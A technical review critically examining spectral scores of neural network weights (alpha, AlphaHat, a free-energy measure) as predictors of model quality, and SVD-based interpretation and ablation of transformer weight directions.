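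The right-hand side is the logarithm of the sum of squared weights. When alpha is close to 1, the largest eigenvalue makes up almost the whole sum, so the two sides nearly agree. At larger alphas, Martin and Mahoney expect the relation to become less accurate, but they support it with simulations and measurements. If AlphaHat is roughly a measure of weight size, its success doesn't establish that the shape of the tail matters.

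Martin, Peng and Mahoney published the best-known version of the result in 2021, again comparing models within a series. Wilson and colleagues later recomputed the scores on the same VGG, ResNet and DenseNet files. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models and runs from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). If the claim is right, the correlation should be negative, because a smaller score should mean higher accuracy. AlphaHat gave −1.00 for the DenseNets and the ResNets and −0.98 for the VGG networks. Alpha alone gave 0.00 for the DenseNets, −0.70 for the ResNets and +0.95 for the VGG networks, where a heavier tail therefore went with lower accuracy.

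### A theory in which 2 is the ideal exponent

Martin and Hinrichs try to derive these scores from statistical physics. Their theory, SETOL, treats a trained layer as a "teacher" and compares it with many random "student" layers that have a similar spectrum. They define the layer's quality as the average overlap between student and teacher, and express it as a formula in the layer's eigenvalues. AlphaHat follows from this formula with further approximations.

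The derivation depends on two testable conditions. The first is that everything that helps the layer generalise lies in the tail of the spectrum, so a network reduced to its tail directions should have about the same test error as the full network. The second is that the eigenvalues in the tail multiply to 1. Eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 0.25 meet this condition, but doubling them raises the product to 8, so an analyst has to choose how to normalise the matrix before checking the product.

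Martin and Hinrichs propose that a layer is ideally trained when alpha is 2 and the product condition holds. In large, well-trained models, they find alpha between 2 and 6 for 80 to 90% of layers and rarely below 2. They read a value below 2 as a sign that the layer may have overfitted, that is, fitted peculiarities of its training examples. Their detailed tests use a network with only three layers, though they also report observations on large published models. To judge a whole model from its layers, they assume that the layers contribute independently, which they acknowledge is a mathematical convenience.

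They justify the boundary at 2 partly by saying that the eigenvalue distribution has infinite variance below it. But for a density proportional to λ^(−α), the variance is infinite for any α up to 3, and the mean becomes infinite at 2. The threshold for infinite variance is 2 for the individual entries of the heavy-tailed random matrices that the theory uses as its model. Trained weight matrices mostly don't have such entries, so the boundary is an analogy that needs experimental support.

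Under SETOL, the ideal alpha is 2, so a layer with an alpha of 2.1 is better than one with 1.7. The rule that smaller is always better would rank them the other way. Martin and Hinrichs also warn that badly labelled or noisy training data can make alpha misleadingly small. They suggest checking a second number, the upper edge of the fitted random bulk divided by the largest eigenvalue.

### Varying the training on purpose

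Published models differ in many ways at once, so a correlation among them can have many causes. To control these differences, Yang, Theisen and colleagues trained 360 transformers to translate German into English (*Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics*, 2022). They used five amounts of training data, from 160,000 to 2.56 million sentence pairs, and eight learning rates, which set the size of each weight update. They combined these with five model widths in one grid and five depths in another. They measured quality by BLEU, which scores a translation by its overlap with a human one.

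One study compared 28 scores in two main groups. Shape scores, such as alpha, describe how quickly the tail of the spectrum falls, and scale scores, such as the sum of squared weights, describe how large the weights are. Scale scores tracked the gap between training and test performance, while shape scores tracked test performance itself.

A user choosing a model needs a prediction of its error on new data, not of the gap between that error and its training error. Suppose model A makes 2% errors on its training data and 10% on new data, while model B makes 15% and 16%. B has the smaller gap, so a score that ordered models perfectly by gap would rank B first, even though A makes fewer errors on new data. The distinction matters most for language models, because they usually don't fit their training data perfectly.

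The shape scores ranked models best when only one factor changed. When Yang and colleagues varied only the amount of data, several shape scores ranked the models almost perfectly. They also worked well across learning rates and, with a few exceptions, across widths. One exception was stable rank, which rises in wider models simply because their matrices are larger. Depth was a poor test because BLEU hardly changed between four and eight layers.

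They also followed each of the 360 models through training. The score with the highest median correlation with BLEU came from fitting an exponential curve, which is not heavy-tailed. The cut-off rate of a truncated power law came second. This suggests that a slowly falling tail goes with better translation, but not that the tail has to follow a power law. The cut-off rate also tracked BLEU both in models that were still improving and in models that had begun to overfit.

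The results were weaker for 51 pretrained transformers that Yang and colleagues downloaded, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. Shape scores beat scale scores here too, but none had a strong rank correlation with quality. They expected the larger or deeper models in each series to have better scores, so even a strong correlation could not have shown whether the scores reflected good training or model size.

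### When pooling reverses the ranking

A score can rank models correctly within every group and still rank them backwards when the groups are pooled. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Take two imaginary series of models:

| Model | Alpha | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Series A, first model | 2.5 | 72% |
| Series A, second model | 3.0 | 70% |
| Series B, first model | 4.0 | 82% |
| Series B, second model | 4.5 | 80% |

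Within each series, the model with the smaller alpha is more accurate, so the rank correlation between alpha and accuracy is −1. Across all four models it is +0.6, because series B has larger alphas but is more accurate for some other reason, such as a better architecture.

In *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (2021), Martin and Mahoney described a Simpson's paradox in which scores that worked within parts of a collection of models showed the opposite trend across the whole collection. Yang and colleagues produced another case by adding translation models trained with very large learning rates. These models trained badly, and the expected trend appeared within groups but reversed when the groups were pooled. They advise keeping poorly trained models from biasing the result. That is sensible when a researcher knows which models are poor, but a user who needs the score to identify poor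 models can't remove them first.

Another case comes from 24 small BERT models with six depths and four widths, where both deeper and wider models perform better. The cut-off rate of the truncated power law correctly ranked wider models above narrower ones, but wrongly ranked shallower models above deeper ones. A different shape score, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance of the fit, got both trends right. Without the test results, a user could not tell which of the two scores to believe.

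### A score from the last layer

Wilson and colleagues propose a different score and give a statistical argument for it. They split a network into its last weight matrix and the earlier layers, which turn each input into a vector of features. They ask how probable the correct training outputs would be, given those features, if the last layer's weights were drawn at random. This probability is the marginal likelihood, and its negative logarithm is the Bayes free energy, so a lower free energy means better features.

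Computing it normally requires the training data. But if the network fits its training outputs exactly, using the smallest last-layer weights that can do so, the last matrix W already contains the necessary information. Apart from terms that are the same for every model trained on the same data, the free energy per output becomes:

$$F = \frac{\lambda}{2m}\,\mathrm{Tr}(W^\top W) - \frac{1}{2m}\log\det(W^\top W) + \frac12\log\frac{2\pi}{\lambda}$$

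Here m is the number of outputs, and λ (elsewhere an eigenvalue) is a regularisation constant that sets how strongly the formula penalises large weights. The first term is proportional to the average eigenvalue of WᵀW. The second depends on the average logarithm of the eigenvalues, so it favours matrices without very small eigenvalues.

For comparing finished models, Wilson and colleagues choose the λ that makes F smallest, which is 1 divided by the average eigenvalue. The first term then equals ½ for every model, and the formula reduces to:

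$$F = \frac{1+\log 2\pi}{2} + \frac12 \log\frac{\text{arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues}}{\text{geometric mean of the eigenvalues}}$$

The arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues is never smaller than their geometric mean, and the two are equal only when all the eigenvalues are equal. For the spectrum (1, 1), both means are 1 and F is 1.42. For (4, 0.25), the geometric mean is still 1 but the arithmetic mean is 2.125, so F rises to 1.80. Multiplying every weight by the same factor scales both means equally and does not change F, which is an advantage over AlphaHat.

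### How flat spectra can be best

Ranking (1, 1) above (4, 0.25) seems to contradict the claim that heavier tails are better. Wilson and colleagues explain this by saying that a trained network usually can't reach the flattest spectra. In their model, the spectrum with the lowest free energy is Marchenko-Pastur, the kind that random weights have. But random weights don't fit a complicated training set, so training has to move the spectrum away from that shape. Among the networks that do fit the data, the score ranks best the one whose spectrum has moved least.

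If the earlier layers only faintly represent something the outputs need, the last layer must amplify it, which creates a large singular value. The last layer can apply similar gains throughout when everything the outputs need is already represented at a suitable strength. On this account, a very uneven spectrum in the last layer is a sign that the features serve some outputs much better than others.

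Wilson and colleagues connect the score to heavy tails by fitting the whole spectrum with a family of curves that has two parameters, κ and β. They describe the tail as heavier when κ rises or β falls. They prove that the ratio κ/β has a best value and that, once a network reaches it, raising κ lowers the free energy. In the Pythia language models, κ/β stayed near its best value from early in training, while κ rose and the test error fell.

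The theorem favours networks that fit the data with spectra as close to random as possible, which is different from favouring heavier tails. Changing κ or β also changes the average eigenvalue, which is proportional to κ/β when the smallest eigenvalue is near zero, so the average must be held fixed to isolate the effect of κ on the spectrum's shape. From the moments that Wilson and colleagues derive, the variance of the eigenvalues divided by their squared mean is γ(1 + 2/κ), where γ is the number of columns divided by the number of rows. For a matrix with four times as many rows as columns, this is 0.75 when κ is 1 and 0.30 when κ is 10, and it approaches the Marchenko-Pastur value of 0.25 as κ grows. Raising κ at a fixed average therefore makes the spectrum more even.

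### What six models can establish

Wilson and colleagues report three main correlations between free energy and accuracy. The correlation is −0.71 for image classifiers from the torchvision library. It is −0.66 for six Pythia models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. It is −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 models, with 2 to 397 billion parameters, on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. All three correlations have the predicted sign, and Wilson and colleagues describe the results as strong evidence.

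Six models are too few to support that description. If there are no ties, 63 of the 720 possible orderings of six models give a correlation of −0.66 or lower, so a score unrelated to accuracy would do at least this well about 9% of the time. For −0.77, the count is 37 orderings, or about 5%. These figures count only correlations in the predicted direction, and counting equally strong ones in either direction doubles them.

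Model size is a more serious problem because it would affect both sets of models in the same way. Larger models in a series usually score higher on such tests. If the free energy also tends to fall with size, it will correlate with accuracy even if it contains no information about how well each model was trained. If each larger model did better than the one before, parameter count alone would have a perfect rank correlation with accuracy across the six models. Wilson and colleagues do not report a comparison that holds size fixed, so their results don't show that the spectrum provides any information beyond the parameter count.

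A model's size also changes the shape of its last matrix, and the free energy depends on shape even before training. The term that compares the two means is about 0.07 for a random matrix with 4096 rows and 1024 columns, and 0.5 for a large square one. The Pythia models' output matrices all have about 50,000 rows, and the larger models have more columns, so random weights would give the larger models slightly worse scores. This effect is probably in the opposite direction to the reported correlation. Shape alone therefore doesn't explain the result, but other effects of size might.

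The derivation doesn't cover these comparisons either. Language models have more possible output tokens than features, so Wilson and colleagues use a second version of the formula. They note that this version can't immediately compare models with different numbers of features, and most models within each series differ in that number. The derivation also assumes that the network fits its training data exactly, which large language models generally don't do. A score can still work where its derivation doesn't apply, but the correlation is then the only evidence for it.

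### Models on which the scores fail

The torchvision result of −0.71 includes more models, but it leaves out two kinds on which the free energy failed: vision transformers and networks that use dropout just before the last layer. Dropout switches off random units during training, and Wilson and colleagues suggest that it may prevent the last layer from forming complex correlations. They report these failures and give results for the excluded models, so readers can compare the scores across four collections.

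| Collection | Free energy | Sum of squared weights | AlphaHat | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older ResNet, VGG and DenseNet files | +0.48 | −0.88 | −0.87 | +0.54 |
| Current torchvision models, without the two excluded kinds | −0.71 | +0.54 | +0.53 | +0.58 |
| Models with dropout | 0.00 | −0.42 | −0.45 | −0.08 |
| Vision transformers | +0.14 | +0.17 | +0.07 | +0.77 |

Each number is the rank correlation between a score and accuracy across the whole collection, and it should be negative if the score works as intended. No score has a clearly negative correlation in all four rows. Alpha's correlation is positive in three rows and close to zero in the fourth, so models with heavier tails tended to be less accurate in most of these comparisons.

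AlphaHat and the sum of squared weights have almost the same correlations in every row, which is consistent with the relation between them given earlier. Both worked well on the older files, but a change in the recipe for training image models reversed their correlations on the current ones. Wilson and colleagues suggest that developers tuned the newer weights so thoroughly that the weights became over-regularised.

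The results within each series also look more precise than they are. The free energy has a correlation of −1.00 for the current ResNets, but there are only five, and the deeper ones are more accurate, so depth would order them equally well. The correlation is also −1.00 for the Wide ResNets, but there are only two, and two models can give only 1 or −1. The correlation for the ResNeXt models is +0.50.

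Yang and colleagues consider reversing a score that reliably correlates with quality in the opposite direction from the one predicted. They reject this because the direction depends on the collection of models. They argue that if a theory predicts that a quantity will rise with quality and it sometimes falls, the theory is incomplete, however strong the correlation. They were writing about scale scores, but the same argument applies to alpha and the free energy.

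### Following one network through training

Comparing saved copies of one network from different stages of training avoids most of these problems, because the architecture, data and size stay the same. Wilson and colleagues trained ResNet-50 image models for 200 epochs (passes through the data) and measured the free energy as test error first fell and then rose. They report correlations of 0.927 and 0.984 between free energy and test error. A positive correlation is the desired result here, because a good model should have low free energy and low test error.

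To get these results, they set λ using the epoch at which test error was lowest. Setting it afresh at every epoch, as they did for finished models, gave a very poor correlation. This matters because of how the formula works. Suppose the spectrum keeps its shape during training and only its average eigenvalue s changes. Apart from a constant, the free energy is then:

$$F = \frac{\lambda s}{2} - \frac12 \log s$$

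This expression is smallest when s equals 1/λ. If λ is set to 1 divided by the average eigenvalue at the best epoch, the free energy must be lowest at that epoch. The average eigenvalue fell during training, so the free energy would fall until the best epoch and then rise, as test error does. The same choice of λ also fixes the "optimal" value of κ/β, so the agreement between that value and the lowest test error largely follows from that choice.

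Wilson and colleagues list this tuning as a limitation and say that deriving λ in advance would let a developer stop training at the right time. Until someone does, the ResNet results describe a curve after the fact and do not predict where overfitting begins. The evidence from language models is better here because both ways of setting λ worked. The correlations were 0.986 for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and 0.965 for the 12-billion-parameter one. But test error mostly falls throughout such a run, so any quantity that moves steadily in one direction, such as the number of training steps, will correlate with it.

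The choice of layer also matters. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, every layer's free energy correlated with test error at above 0.9. In the largest Pythia model, the attention matrices that compute queries and keys correlated strongly in the wrong direction in most layers. An analyst who tried many layers and reported only the best would nearly always find one that seemed to work.

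Wilson and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of image, and trained a ResNet-18 until it had memorised them. The shuffled labels contain nothing useful to learn, so no model can beat 10% accuracy, and the best one spreads its confidence evenly over the ten classes. After the network had memorised the labels, the free energy still followed the test error closely, with λ again fixed at one value, and the overall correlation was 0.819. The same family of curves also fitted the weight spectrum well, so a good fit doesn't show that a network has learned anything that applies to new data. The free energy may be tracking how overconfident the network has become, which is useful to know but differs from how much it has learned.

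Very long training can also make a network lose its ability to do well on new data. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* describes this failure in networks that had grokked, meaning that they fit their training data early but began to do well on new data only much later. It looks for the failure using alpha and correlation traps, the outlying eigenvalues that remain after shuffling. SETOL gives a reason to watch for alpha falling below 2 in such a run. Some traps are harmless, so a developer who finds one should check the model's performance on test data before discarding it.

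### Comparisons that a spectral score can support

A spectral score is most reliable when the models have the same architecture and training data and differ in one known factor, such as the learning rate or the strength of a penalty on large weights. Corresponding matrices then have the same shape, so random weights would give every model about the same score. The terms that the free-energy formula leaves out are also equal across the models, because the training data is the same. Changing one factor at a time prevents Simpson's paradox, as long as the analyst doesn't pool the results.

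Even then, the direction of the trend needs checking. Among the translation models, Yang and colleagues found that a smaller exponent went with a higher BLEU score when each model had its best learning rate and depth. At other settings, the relation could reverse. A developer with twenty versions of a model could measure test accuracy for five or six that cover the range, check whether the spectral score orders them correctly, and, if it does, use it to choose which of the others to test first. Training each setting more than once would show whether the spectral score varies more between settings than between repeated runs.

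The score should also predict test results better than simpler measures do. These include the parameter count when comparing models of different sizes, the number of training steps when comparing copies saved during one run, and the sum of squared weights, which did as well as AlphaHat in most of the collections above. The analyst should choose the layers, the score and any constant such as λ before looking at test results.

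None of the evidence supports ranking models from different developers by their spectra. Such models usually differ in architecture, size, data and training recipe, and each of these can change a score or reverse its meaning. An unusual layer in a downloaded model, such as one with an alpha far below 2, is still worth investigating. The user can compare it with the same layer in other models from the same series, check it for a few outsized weights, and then test the model on its intended task.

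## Reading singular vectors and testing them by removal

Two weight matrices can have identical singular values but amplify different inputs, because their singular vectors differ. In 2022, Millidge and Black, researchers at the AI company Conjecture, used the logit lens to read these vectors as words, then deleted some of them to test how this affected the network.

### From a matrix to lists of words

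The method works on any matrix with one side in the residual stream, because the output layer can convert vectors in that stream into token scores. An MLP has two such matrices, one that takes input from the stream and one that adds output to it. An attention head also has two, a value matrix that maps from the stream and an output matrix that maps back to it. Millidge and Black decomposed the product of these two, the OV matrix, because each can undo a rescaling of the other.

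Let v, σ and u be the input direction, gain and output direction of one triple in the SVD. For a matrix that adds to the residual stream, the analyst applies the logit lens to each u and reads the top ten or twenty tokens. Doing the same with each v of an MLP's input matrix suggests what the matrix responds to. Reversing the signs of both u and v leaves the matrix unchanged, so the analyst should read the lowest-scoring tokens as well as the highest.

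*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022), which interprets weights in terms of tokens without the SVD, gives two reasons for reading only the top of a vector's ranked token list. The highest-scoring tokens contribute most when the vector enters the residual stream, and the model's output also comes from the top of this kind of ranking.

### What GPT-2's directions look like

Millidge and Black worked mainly on GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. One head in layer 22 produced lists about reading, writing and the media, with separate directions for writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. Another head in that layer had no common theme, but one of its directions had words for fire at one end and for ice at the other. Some heads gave only punctuation patterns and lists with no visible theme.

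The results also varied by type of matrix:

| Matrix | What the word lists looked like |
|---|---|
| Attention, OV | Often one broad topic per head, fading after roughly 30 to 50 directions |
| MLP input | Many unrelated topics, some still readable beyond 50 directions but few by 100 |
| MLP output | Readable, though with fewer clear themes in GPT-2 medium |
| Attention, query-key | Almost nothing readable |

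They labelled 960 directions by hand, 40 from each MLP input matrix, and accepted a direction if about 70 to 80% of its tokens shared a theme. The accepted share rose steadily with depth. They then used GPT-3 to label the top 30 directions of every MLP matrix in three sizes of GPT-2, and the share it accepted rose from about 40–50% in early layers to 80–90% in late ones. In the hand labelling, the direction with the largest gain in a layer was usually unreadable and the middle ones were clearest, but GPT-3 accepted about the same share at every position.

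*Traveling Words* (2023) repeated the analysis with both the input and output directions of attention heads. It found no readable pattern in the heads of layer 0 and only one readable head in layer 5, with lists about politics and chemistry. This fits the trend with depth.

As a control, Millidge and Black applied the method to matrices of random numbers, and the lists had no themes. The themes therefore don't come from the output layer alone. But the singular vectors of a random matrix can point anywhere in the residual stream, so this control only shows that a trained matrix uses a meaningful part of the stream, not that its singular vectors are the right directions within that part. If most of a head's directions concern writing and media, a random mixture of its top ten might also produce a list on those topics. Comparing the singular vectors with such mixtures would show whether the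 SVD adds anything.

The labeller needs a control too. GPT-3 tended to invent themes for meaningless lists, and using a second prompt to check its answers only partly corrected this. Running the same labeller on lists from random matrices would show how much to discount the 80–90% figure.

### Where a word list misleads

The logit lens assumes that directions inside a model are compatible with its output layer. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, considers this assumption reasonable for the residual stream, but less so inside attention and MLP modules or in models whose representations rotate from layer to layer. The unreadable directions in early layers may therefore be meaningful in a form that the output layer can't translate.

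Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing which weights to analyse. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) splits the weights of single neurons into readable parts. It tests this on two layers of a Gemma model and two of a Llama model, chosen because their weights align well with the vocabulary, so success there is weak evidence that the method works on other layers. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) avoids the problem by taking the SVD of the output matrix, which requires no translation between layers.

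The direction with the largest gain also tends to be a poor guide to what a matrix does. In GPT-2 it usually has the most common tokens at one end and the rarest at the other, so a summary that reported only this direction for each head would describe many heads as being about common words such as "the" and "and".

Even a list with a clear theme may mislead, because readers are good at finding something that fifteen words have in common. An explanation is easier to test when it predicts which texts will activate the direction. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) treats the two ends of each direction as separate candidates and searches 5 million tokens for the texts that activate each end most. A language model writes an explanation from 16 of these texts, and the explanation is scored on 28 examples, of which 8 activate the direction. The score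 has to account for this imbalance, because an explanation that always predicted "inactive" would be right on 20 of the 28.

*From Weights to Concepts* (2026), which studies the image-and-text model CLIP, argues that the nearest tokens capture only part of a direction's meaning. It instead describes each singular vector as a combination of a few concepts. The method favours combinations whose concepts fit together, which makes the descriptions easier to read but could make a direction seem more coherent than it is.

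### Perpendicular vectors and slanted features

The singular vectors of a matrix are perpendicular to one another, but the features a network learns can lie at any angle. If an attention head uses similar directions for "fire" and "smoke", at most one can match a singular vector exactly. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) asked when features should nevertheless match singular vectors in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*.

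They built a small model with 20 known features in 10 dimensions and trained an attention head to respond when one feature was in the query token (the token that attends) and another was in the key token (the token it attends to). The head's query-key matrix developed one large singular value, and its two singular vectors matched the two features. Training also moved both features until they were perpendicular to all the others. The singular vectors still matched the features in a larger experiment with 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs for the head to detect. In that experiment each pair had a different target score, which helps keep the singular values apart.

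For a single pair, they prove what the query-side singular vector will be:

$$u \propto \Sigma^{-1}x, \qquad \Sigma = XX^\top$$

Here x is the feature that the head should detect, and the columns of X are all the features that can appear in the query token. If the features spread evenly in every direction, Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix and u points along x. Otherwise, u may be a good detector for x without pointing in its direction. For example, suppose the only features are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), which are 37 degrees apart. The singular vector that detects (1, 0) is (0.6, −0.8). This vector is perpendicular to (0.8, 0.6), so the head ignores that feature, but the vector is also 53 degrees away from (1, 0).

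Nobody knows the true features of real models, so Franco and colleagues tested for matches indirectly. If singular directions match the true features, each attention score should come mostly from a few directions, and they report this pattern in GPT-2 and Pythia. This is only supporting evidence, because a head with a few very large gains can produce the same pattern without any match. Their theory also covers only query-key matrices, the type for which Millidge and Black's word lists failed. Millidge and Black suspect that these matrices often deal with syntax or position rather than topics. If so, a direction could match a real feature and still produce a meaningless list.

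Singular vectors also become unstable when their gains are nearly equal. If two gains are exactly equal, any rotation of the two directions within their shared plane gives an equally valid SVD. A nearly equal pair behaves almost as badly:

$$\begin{pmatrix}10&0.05\\0.05&9.9\end{pmatrix}$$

Without the off-diagonal entries, the singular vectors lie along the two axes. Setting those entries to 0.05, half a percent of the larger gain, rotates the vectors by 22.5 degrees. If the smaller gain were 5 instead of 9.9, the same change would rotate them by about half a degree. Millidge and Black replied that the gains in their OV matrices fall roughly exponentially and are not especially close together. That is a fair reply for a head with 64 directions, but an MLP matrix in GPT-2 medium has 1,024, and its gains are closer together. An analyst can check for this problem by adding a little noise to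 the weights and seeing whether the word lists change. If they do, only the plane or larger space that the vectors share is well defined, and single vectors within it should not get labels.

### Bilinear layers, which decompose exactly

The SVD ignores the nonlinear function between an MLP's matrices. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, removed that function. Many current models use gated MLPs, which compute two linear maps of the input, pass one through a nonlinear function and multiply the results entry by entry. A bilinear MLP omits the nonlinear function:

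$$g(x) = P\big((Wx)\odot(Vx)\big)$$

Every output is then a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs. For any chosen output direction, the weights of this sum form a symmetric matrix Q, and its eigenvectors split the output exactly:

$$x^\top Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i (v_i^\top x)^2$$

A layer that multiplies its two inputs, a and b, has eigenvectors along (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the product can be written as ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)². For inputs of 3 and 1, this gives 4 − 1 = 3. Each eigenvector contributes separately, and finding them requires no data.

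Pearce and colleagues tested this on small image classifiers. For handwritten digits, only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were large. The top eigenvectors for the digit 5 detected its upper stroke in different positions. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. In models trained without added noise, some eigenvectors were concentrated on stray pixels, a visible sign of overfitting.

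They also used a puzzle with a known answer, in which a classifier labels an image "true" if it resembles either a particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. The decomposition gave one large eigenvalue, and its eigenvector computed this comparison. They had to train a bilinear model because the method does not work on the puzzle's original network.

The same restriction applies to every existing model with ordinary MLPs. Pearce and colleagues report that bilinear models reach the same loss as ordinary ones for equal training time, and slightly higher loss for equal data. But the decomposition is exact only within one layer and for one output direction at a time. Two stacked layers multiply inputs in groups of four, which a single set of eigenvectors can't describe. The eigenvectors of Q are also perpendicular and become unstable when eigenvalues are close, so even an exact decomposition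 can be hard to interpret.

### Deleting a direction

Deleting a direction means subtracting its term, σuvᵀ, from the matrix. Millidge and Black did this with the fire direction in layer 22 and gave the model a prompt that called for the word "fire". The probability of "fire" fell much more than when they deleted other directions from the same head, and it rose when they deleted a direction associated with ice.

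This is a weak test of what the direction represents in the network. Layer 22 is close to the output, and the logit lens had already shown that the direction raises the score of "fire", so deleting it should almost automatically lower that score whenever the prompt activates it. They also found that single deletions rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, and attributed this to other layers doing similar work.

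Larger experiments delete a band of directions and measure performance on several tasks. They need a control, because damaging any large matrix may hurt a model. A fair control has to match the band in energy (total squared size) as well as in number of directions, because the same number of random directions can hold a very different amount of energy. In the earlier example with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1, the top direction holds half the total energy and each of the others holds 0.5%.

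Even then, the effect on the output can differ because it also depends on the inputs $x$. Deleting a direction changes the output by a mean squared amount of $\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[(v^\top x)^2]$, so a direction with a small gain $\sigma$ may still matter.

### Small singular values

The best-known deletion experiment seemed to show that small singular values harm performance. *The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023) introduced layer-selective rank reduction (LASER), which keeps only a matrix's largest singular values. For example, keeping a fraction of 0.1 in a matrix whose shorter side is 4,096 leaves 409 directions. LASER improved performance on several reasoning benchmarks when applied to MLP matrices in fairly deep layers. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) notes that the best fraction to keep was below 0.2 for many datasets.

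As they removed more directions, performance typically rose and then fell. In GPT-J, the best layer to remove directions from varied by task, so a user who finds a gain by searching over layers should confirm it on separate test data.

*Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* also reports that, on examples LASER corrected, the full model had often predicted a generic word. The deleted directions therefore seem to have contributed common word associations that competed with the right answer, rather than noise. Those associations could be useful on other text.

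Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, compared the input directions of each weight matrix in BERT, Pythia and Llama 3.1 8B with the eigenvectors of the activations entering that matrix. In one BERT matrix, directions with unusually large and unusually small singular values both had cosine similarities above 0.5 with some eigenvector. The best match for a random direction in 768 dimensions would usually be about 0.12. Directions with singular values inside the Marchenko-Pastur range matched much less well.

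In Pythia, the large singular directions began to match the activations within the first 1,000 training updates, but the smallest ones in the MLP did so only much later. Staats and colleagues report that removing small singular values could appear harmless before fine-tuning on a task, but removing them after fine-tuning significantly reduced performance. This may explain why LASER could help a pretrained model while similar pruning harms a fine-tuned one. They also warn that pruning could undo alignment training, which is a reasonable concern but extends a result about task performance to a different kind of training.

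### Deleting the top one percent

Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, removed directions from the other end of the spectrum. They used the weights alone to choose a block of 9 to 12 middle and late layers in each of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 14B and Phi-3 Mini. In the main experiment they removed the top 1% of directions from the query and key matrices. These directions held between 31% and 41% of the energy, although a head with 128 directions lost only two.

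Average scores on five reasoning benchmarks fell by 22 to 27 points, depending on the model. Random changes with the same singular values as the deleted part cost about 3 points. The deletion did more damage than the average of five such random changes in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and the difference was statistically significant in 18. On Llama, they compared it with several other edits:

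| Edit to the query and key matrices | Average score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9 | 0 |
| Delete the top 1% of directions | 35.1 | 22.8 |
| Delete them and add random directions with the same gains | 50.9 | 7.0 |
| Add noise outside the top directions, matched on activation size | 54.4 | 3.5 |
| Add random directions with the same gains | 54.8 | 3.1 |
| Delete the lowest 1% of directions | 57.3 | 0.6 |

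The 7-point drop is hard to reconcile with the rest. The edit that caused it deletes the top 1%, as the main experiment does, and then adds random directions. Random directions can't restore lost information, yet the score was almost 16 points higher than after deletion alone. Perhaps they help by keeping the attention scores large. But rescaling the remaining weights to restore their total size did not help, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, still fell by 25.9 points. Shihab and colleagues interpret the 7-point drop as evidence that the learned directions matter, since the edit did more harm than random changes alone. Until someone explains or replicates this result, it's unclear how much of the 22.8-point drop from deletion alone comes from losing the learned directions themselves.

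The 22.8 figure is also uncertain because a breakdown by component in the same paper gives 19.5 for what appears to be the same edit. Both figures are far above the random control. A test with edits of different strengths also supports the effect. Reducing the top gains to 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% of their original size lowered Llama's accuracy on GSM8K from 57.8% to 53.9%, 46.8%, 38.6% and 32.7%, respectively.

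How important a direction appears depends on the task used to test it. Deleting the query-key directions cut accuracy on GSM8K by 25 points but raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by only 0.10, so an analyst who measured only perplexity would have called these directions unimportant. The damage also extended beyond reasoning tests. Scores fell by 11.8 points on a test of working out what words refer to in a long text, 3.5 points on a test of following instructions and 1.9 points on a test of common sense.

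Shihab and colleagues also classified errors on 400 problems. Errors in which the model assigned a value to the wrong person or object rose from 12% to 33%, while arithmetic errors rose only from 20% to 24%. Together with the result on long texts, this suggests that the directions help the model track which value belongs to what, a narrower role than "reasoning".

### From damage to meaning

The drop in a model's score after an edit does not measure the edited part's share of the computation. When Shihab and colleagues edited nine Llama layers one at a time, the drops on GSM8K added up to 99.5 points, more than the model's original score. Editing all nine together lowered the score by 34.3 points. Layers may depend on one another, so damage to any of them can spoil the same answer. Other layers can also compensate for an edit, making the drop misleadingly small.

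A deletion can also do damage without removing any information. If activations have a large average along v, the direction adds nearly the same vector to every token, and later layers may have adapted to that constant. Writing the average activation as x̄ separates the two parts:

$$\sigma u\,(v^\top x) = \sigma u\,(v^\top \bar{x}) + \sigma u\,v^\top(x-\bar{x})$$

An analyst can keep the constant part of the activations along a direction and delete only the part that varies between tokens. If this avoids most of the damage caused by deleting both parts, the network was relying on the constant part and not on differences between tokens along that direction.

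To test a label, the analyst should write down the expected damage before deleting the direction. If a word list suggests that a direction relates to newspapers, deleting it should hurt predictions in passages about newspapers more than in equally difficult passages on other subjects. It should also hurt predictions in the newspaper passages more than deleting other directions with a similar average effect on the output. Some of the newspaper passages should contain none of the listed words, because the logit lens already predicts that the deletion will lower those words' scores. If predictions in passages about sport and cooking worsen just as much, the label is wrong, though the direction may still be important.

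## Finding what fine-tuning changed

A weight matrix combines the effects of all its training, which is one reason labels for its singular vectors are hard to test. Model diffing narrows the question to what fine-tuning changed by comparing a fine-tuned model with the model it started from (the base). Researchers can compare the two models' weights, activations, sparse-autoencoder latents or output scores.

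### Why a difference is easier to read

Fine-tuning usually takes a small fraction of the computation used to train the base model, so most of a fine-tuned matrix is still the base matrix, including what is left of its random starting values. Subtracting the base matrix leaves only the change. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, hypothesise that such short training mostly reweights behaviours the model already has, so the change may be fairly simple.

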